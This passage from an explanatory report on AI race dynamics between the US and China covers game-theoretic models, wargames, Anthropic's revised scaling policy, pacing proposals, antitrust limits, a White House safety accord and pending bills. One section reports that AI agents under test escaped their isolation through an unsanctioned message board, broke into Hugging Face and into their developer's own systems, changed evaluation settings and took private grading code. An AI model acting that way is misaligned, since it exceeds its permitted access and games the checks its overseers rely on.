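and a stag hunt if c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%, that gain is 2.4. With a cost of 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. With a cost of 4, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by holding back as well and only 4.4 by accelerating.

In this model a country always wants to accelerate if its rival does, because the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This assumption may make mutual racing look more stable than it is. If a second reckless project adds to the danger, a country has some reason to stay careful even when its rival isn't.

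Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because both sides then have something to lose if cooperation breaks down. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a simpler test. If the other side has paused, building brings a chance of winning and a chance of doom, while pausing keeps things as they are. Pausing is better when the risk of doom is above 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, above 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and above 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

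This test does not include how bad it would be to lose. A country can't lose to a rival that has really stopped, so the fear of losing can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does mean a country needs more confidence in its rival before pausing. With the essay's payoffs, suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and that building carries a 20% risk of it. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 71% confident. This is why so much depends on verification, which means checking that the other side has kept its word rather than trusting it.

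One reader of the essay objected that leaders might value winning far more than the author allows. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may fear that a delay would mean dying before the cure arrives. By the essay's test, such a leader would tolerate a much higher risk of doom before pausing.

### The Manhattan Trap and a newer model

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also undermine the case for it. They accept two of these assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this and act to survive, and consider what else would follow from them.

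If one state were about to gain such an advantage, its nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand what was coming, if it kept a huge project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race. In the last case, the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. A system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The few people who controlled it would also have overwhelming power over their own country.

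They conclude that the race is a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

The argument is effective against anyone who says that superintelligence would be all-powerful but treats building it as an ordinary arms programme. It does not establish the payoffs, though. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and a government that thinks the chance is tiny could still see a prisoner's dilemma. Concentrated power also endangers citizens more than the leaders who make the decision, and some leaders might welcome it.

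Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing serves a state's own interests. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they draw from surveys of researchers. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

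- If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to secure victory. If one state is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale, it prefers to pause whenever the other does, however mild the catastrophe. The state that is behind races against a pausing leader unless a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, so it may be harder to persuade to pause.

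A state that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, so a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. The results therefore apply less to a full moratorium than the paper suggests. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

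In all the models, a high enough shared risk makes cooperation possible, but two governments, such as Washington and Beijing, may judge that risk differently. If one thinks the chance of disaster is 20% and the other thinks it is 1%, the game can be a stag hunt for the more worried government and a prisoner's dilemma for the less worried one, so an agreement has to appeal to the less worried government.

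### What happens when people play the race

Role-playing games offer some evidence about how people behave under this kind of pressure. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies competing to develop ever more powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Katzke and Futerman cite its finding that the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A state that was behind could feel justified in attacking because no treaty protected it from what the winner might do next.

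That outcome fits the argument of *The Manhattan Trap*, but the games are not an experiment. The results are facilitators' observations, and no comparison group played under different conditions. The rules reflect the designers' assumptions about how AI develops, and players face no real consequences for starting a war.

RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials who must recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government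 for support.

Participants split along much the same line as the models. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. People who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage more seriously considered options that could destabilise relations with China, and favoured a faster response that would bypass normal government procedures. Many participants also wanted a way to check the technical claims, since both the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement might have been wrong.

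This is useful evidence that people's beliefs about the prize affect how much danger they will accept, but it can't show how often a real government would choose to race. There were only six runs, and China's decision to race was scripted, so no participant could test whether an early offer of restraint might have changed it.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In the basic model, a leader facing maximum enmity can spend exactly its lead on safety. If enmity is 0.5, it can spend twice its lead, because the follower is less willing to take risks. The practical benefit depends on how much that extra caution reduces the danger.

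The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates a 40% overall chance that misaligned AI takes over. If Anthropic led by three months and used the time to be more careful, he thinks the chance would still be perhaps 20%. Not all of that drop comes from the extra time, since the lower figure also assumes that a relatively careful company is in front. He expects a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, to lower the risk substantially, but gives no figure and doubts that anyone will have that long.

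Even so, 20% is a very high risk for what Greenblatt regards as an optimistic case. His main reason for putting it that high is that recursive self-improvement could fit many years of progress into one. Safety methods that work on today's models might then fail on systems far more capable than people, and developers would have only months to find replacements. A company could use AI to speed up safety research, but nobody knows whether that research would keep pace.

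A lead in chips could help more than a lead in models. A country with seven times its rival's compute could match the compute its rival uses to develop new capabilities and use the remaining six-sevenths for safety work. Greenblatt thinks this would help, but warns that it might not gain much calendar time at the most dangerous moment. If AI is already doing the research, capabilities could keep advancing very fast even after a developer cuts the compute for that research by a factor of five or ten.

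A developer can also lose its lead to theft. Greenblatt thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. A developer that spends three months making its AI safer gains little if a rival copies the unfinished version in the first week and deploys it without the remaining precautions.

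## How AI companies reason and act when a rival state may get ahead

The leading American companies say they would spend a lead on precautions, and they defend building advanced AI with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does.
2. It matters who builds it first, because a careless developer is more likely to lose control of it and an authoritarian government is more likely to abuse it.
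3. Companies in democracies are safer on both counts, and some of them are more careful than others.
4. The careful ones should therefore stay at or near the front.

A company that fears being overtaken can use this argument to reject any delay, while one with a comfortable lead can use it to justify slowing down, since the purpose of leading was to be careful. The argument also has a weakness unrelated to China, because every company can believe it is the careful one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that each lab may then conclude that it should keep going. A company that joins a race because others are racing also gives them another reason to hurry.

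### Anthropic and the "entente"

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning than its rivals. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build up AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the economic benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries found it better to join than to compete. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found much the same plan in an essay Amodei published in June 2026.

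In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority owners in China or other restricted places, wherever those companies operate. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that no other frontier company had done this. The ban costs Anthropic some sales, but it also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to train on Claude's outputs, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

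### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in September 2023. The policy tied each level of AI ability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

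Anthropic removed this commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow its own recommendations. The two lists differ most for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that not even a top-tier state could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all its critical development work and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews.

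Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post accompanying the policy. First, it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, politicians in Washington had turned from safety towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, since a RAND report had called the security needed to stop the most capable states "currently not possible".

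The policy document also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The document concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

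This reasoning would apply even if every frontier developer were American. Anthropic's case for continuing to compete with OpenAI or Google rests almost entirely on being the safer developer. Its other argument, about what the winner would do with the technology, applies only to China.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it lists three further versions by the end of May. But people had valued the pause commitment because it was supposed to hold even when inconvenient. If a company can rewrite such a promise as the threshold approaches, its rivals have little reason to rely on its next one.

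In June Anthropic's research institute said instead that it expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, the institute's conditions for a meaningful pause include the participation of several well-resourced labs in several countries, a way for each lab to check the others, and agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

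### The Hugging Face break-in and the September essay

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while the company was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents, building on the work of others, also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The company called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

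Amodei gives the incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He accepts that the damage was small, but fears what more capable agents with the same faults could do. He says similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. His other reason is the recent speed-up from recursive self-improvement. Both reasons concern dangers that American companies are creating themselves. He treats China as a limit on how far those companies can slow down.

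He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
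- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) could now greatly reduce the risk.

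His numbers are hard to reconcile. Most estimates put the American lead over China at three to nine months, so even if American companies slowed down by the whole lead, the most he would allow, they would not gain a year. The remaining time has to come from slowing China, through an agreement or chip controls. The limit may be somewhat looser than he suggests, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. If those models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and a month's delay in America might shorten the lead by less than a month.

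### What Anthropic has done since

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, a practice that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had since encouraged across the industry. He also proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

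Anthropic announced two delays. It postponed the first large stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident forced the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, adds that the training moved from November to January, that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 people from core development to safety, alignment and monitoring, and that it has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

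Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, that length grows by about 8% in 14 days and 27% in six weeks. Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, during which it would grow by about 40% to 67%. The 14-day rule is therefore mostly a trial of the method. It also lets developers keep using older models for research, so it slows progress by less than 14 days per model.

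The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. Lotz reports that Amodei called it "very substantial" in comparison with American competitors, because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But investors did not seem to mind. Michael Parekh noted in his newsletter that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though the rise may have had other causes.

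On December 6, Amodei said the American AI industry should not pause unless the pause was global and included China, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". 杨 reports that Amodei also wanted the pause to be verifiable and thought it even less likely to last.

He considered a general slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and restrict China's access to chips, while Beijing would hold back its own developers because powerful AI threatens the Communist Party. This scenario requires no agreement, but it depends on Beijing seeing the danger as he does while Washington tries to keep China behind.

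### The other American developers

OpenAI has cited the Chinese threat when asking the government for help in moving faster, though the measures it requested would have benefited it even if China had no AI industry. In March 2025 it told the White House that DeepSeek's success showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked the federal government to override state AI laws and to protect its right to train on copyrighted works, warning that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such material and Americans could not. That October, again citing China, it asked for a national effort to build 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year.

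After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's leaders changed their emphasis. In a reply to Amodei, reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators on similar terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worth making to keep up confidence in American companies.

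On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better.

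Perplexity is a convenient measure because a lab can calculate it precisely. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. This can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. The objection is strong. Companies could still agree on limits, but they need a measure that captures what they are trying to limit.

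In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which partly justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and saying that democracies should lead. By early 2026, according to Semafor, he and Amodei were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

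People have cited rivalry with China as a reason both to keep AI models closed and to release them openly. In July 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended publishing the weights of Meta's models, arguing that Chinese spies could probably steal them anyway and that secrecy would mainly deprive smaller American companies and universities of access.

Elon Musk, who backed Amodei's call in September, had already signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all labs to stop training the most powerful models for six months. No lab paused, and that July he announced his own lab. His record shows that someone can publicly endorse a slowdown with little sacrifice when they expect everyone else to continue.

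### Whose interests the argument serves

Dave Karpf, an academic who studies politics and technology, believes Amodei is sincere but does not think this settles much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all the proposals in the September essay benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

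Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that governments require banks to admit supervisors and can punish the banks severely. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, many would eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's backers paid them well, they would not be independent. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that had approved its accounts.

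In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to require AI companies to admit evaluators, and says that complying with the new law should not protect companies from being sued for harm. This would address part of the problem, but the evaluators would not be independent unless the law also settled who chose and paid them.

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, makes a similar accusation from the other side of politics, that Anthropic uses real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would entrench its position. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. An argument can suit a company and still be true, but when it does suit the company, there is reason to look at what the company gives up. Anthropic has given up six weeks and some staff time, and it chose the amount itself.

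The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a harsher statement against Anthropic on November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause commitment. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories want AI development to speed up and others want it to stop, so the statement shows broad distrust of Anthropic more than agreement on what the company should do.

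### Whether leading makes the race faster

Amodei's November essay addresses the same accusation. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it adopts good practices and makes competitors copy them, and he denies that the strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Competitors have copied some of Anthropic's practices, as when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy within months of the first version.

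Amodei says that a company has more influence when it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example, it leads others to copy both the example and the race. He thinks that is a poor trade if the safety standards at the top are still far too low. Amodei himself says that setting an example works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the case for taking the lead to set one.

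Nobody can measure which effect is larger, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. The technical effect lasts longer, because rivals keep what they learn from an advance but can abandon a safety framework, as Anthropic did with part of its own.

Anthropic mostly speeds up American rivals, and it would lose ground to them first if it paused. China matters more to how long a slowdown could last once all the American companies had joined.

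### Whether slowing down helps China

Some critics think Amodei is already too cautious. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that the plan threatens both. A developer cannot recall a model that anyone may download, so rules requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would discourage American open-weight models. China already leads in open-weight models, and Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

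That is a real drawback, and a law on frontier models would have to address it. But American companies were keeping their best models closed well before anyone proposed pacing, so Anthropic's plan is not the main reason for China's lead in open models. Leavy's objection about superintelligence applies to a slowdown that lasts longer than the American lead, and Amodei also opposes such a slowdown.

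In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety measures campaigners ask for, such as tests and reports, would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8 to 9.9 times. Deliberately holding back capabilities for months would reduce America's advantage much more.

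### How antitrust law limits an agreement

If no company can safely slow down alone, they could all agree to slow down together, but American law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

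Arguing that the pause is for safety might not defeat an antitrust claim. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company that relied on that possibility would face years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

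The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities triggers a pause, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is fixed. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

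*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has therefore asked the US government for an antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. By Felstead's account, each company is free to slow down on its own, so the plaintiffs would need to show that the companies had agreed to. The suit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public statements about slowing down.

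*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because a few companies with permission to agree on the pace of development could also use that permission to protect their profits.

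Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require every frontier developer to stop when its models cross defined thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and none of them would lose ground to an American rival. The law would need no agreement with Beijing as long as the delay stayed shorter than the American lead. But he considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

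## How governments trade regulation against speed

Congress has not required frontier developers to stop at any threshold, and fear of a Chinese lead is a large part of the reason. The day after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said some guardrails were possible, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

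Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said two days later that a moratorium would make America "lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He added that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. These positions conflict, because China would gain as much ground if American companies slowed down by choice as it would if Congress ordered them to. His argument therefore counts against any long halt, voluntary or ordered, but not against lighter rules. Johnson himself wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers.

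In June, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September, he told an event hosted by Breitbart that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, that corresponds to an enmity of 1 in the race models, at which a country races at any risk short of certain disaster. Bessent was probably not comparing Chinese leadership with human extinction, but an official who took his words literally would reject every safety rule that slowed development. His remark also concerned China pulling away, which goes much further than catching up.

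### Power, data centres and the military

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a programme to win the race to artificial general intelligence. The programme would have resembled the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and would have given AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear government contracts.

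The Trump administration chose to remove obstacles for private companies. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The plan's policies, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begin with deregulation. Federal agencies are to repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related money, so a state with strict laws could lose funding.

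The plan compares the United States with China most specifically on electricity. The White House wrote that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, while China has rapidly built out its grid. The plan proposes exempting many data-centre projects from full environmental review, speeding up other permits and offering federal land for data centres and their power plants. Competition with China is a stronger argument for these measures than against safety rules, because chips are America's largest advantage and cannot run without power.

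Trump has aimed many of his warnings about China at people who want to limit data centres, but the prospect of a Chinese lead in AI has failed to persuade many people who live near the sites. Voters notice a higher electricity bill at once, while the harm from a Chinese lead is distant and uncertain. ChinaTechNews.com reports that state lawmakers are introducing restrictions at a record pace, as communities object to electricity costs, water use and noise. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered developers seeking state permits to make legally binding commitments on energy prices and environmental protection.

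The plan calls for "aggressive" adoption of AI in the armed forces. The Pentagon would automate more of its work and arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Officials would also regularly compare how widely American, rival and enemy security agencies use AI. These comparisons could help prevent a mistake like the US Air Force's overestimate of the Soviet missile force in the 1950s, or cause one if they are inaccurate.

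The plan also supports some safety research, partly for military reasons. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model risky to use where lives are at stake. The White House therefore proposed a defence research programme on understanding and controlling AI. It also proposed data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Fear of a rival can be a reason to make AI more reliable and harder to steal, as long as the work doesn't take much time.

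In November 2025, Trump applied the commission's Manhattan Project comparison to a different project. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Department is to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents in one platform, then use it on at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

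The order differs from the commission's recommendation because it aims to apply AI to science rather than to reach AGI first. It also had no defined budget and came amid what Scientific American called massive cuts to federal research grants. It gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show that the platform worked on a single problem, if money was available. Private investment by the largest American technology companies is the spending that most resembles a Manhattan Project.

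### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's safety measures in 2026 have been voluntary. In June Trump signed an order under which developers could choose to share advanced models with the government. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who welcomed the order but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials and companies settled on another voluntary framework in August.

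The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, after the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at other companies. Its name uses Trump's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

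1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

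The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text says laws might follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility".

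Outside auditors are an improvement for companies that had none. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers sets a level of ability at which a company must stop. New evidence also suggested that internal warnings are not enough. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have acted on those warnings, but under the accord nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

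The accord does not bind Chinese developers, even morally. Three days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump did not want to work with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stricter state laws. A fourth bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence.

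| Bill | Main provisions | Likely cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator, evaluations and blocking power described above, but no binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Later sales and public use, with less effect on research inside the company |
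| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm by AI to third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Potentially large, depending on the limits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | A halt at the frontier |

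No American law can stop a company in China from training a model there, so the bills differ mainly in how much of the American lead they could use up. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would leave most of that lead intact if the regulator worked quickly. The SAFE AI Act would let officials match the limit on growth to the size of the lead, much as Amodei proposes, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months or so, those tasks will be more than twenty times as long by then.

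The proposed ban depends far more on what China does. It could greatly reduce the danger if China stopped too. If China continued, the ban would make sense only for someone who thinks American superintelligence would very probably end in disaster, or that a Chinese victory would be little worse than an American one. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, according to *Reason* magazine. That ban would target the process that could make a lead of a few months decisive, but China would get the speed-up first if it carried on.

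Superville and Tang write that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed for years, so the China argument has added to an existing reluctance to regulate.

### What safety rules would cost

Johnson's warning was about a moratorium, but opponents of regulation often make the same claim about any safety rule. The blogger Scott Alexander tested this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. His estimate runs as follows:

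1. America has about ten times as much AI compute as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years.
2. Two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might pay $25 million for similar work.
3. Training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1%.
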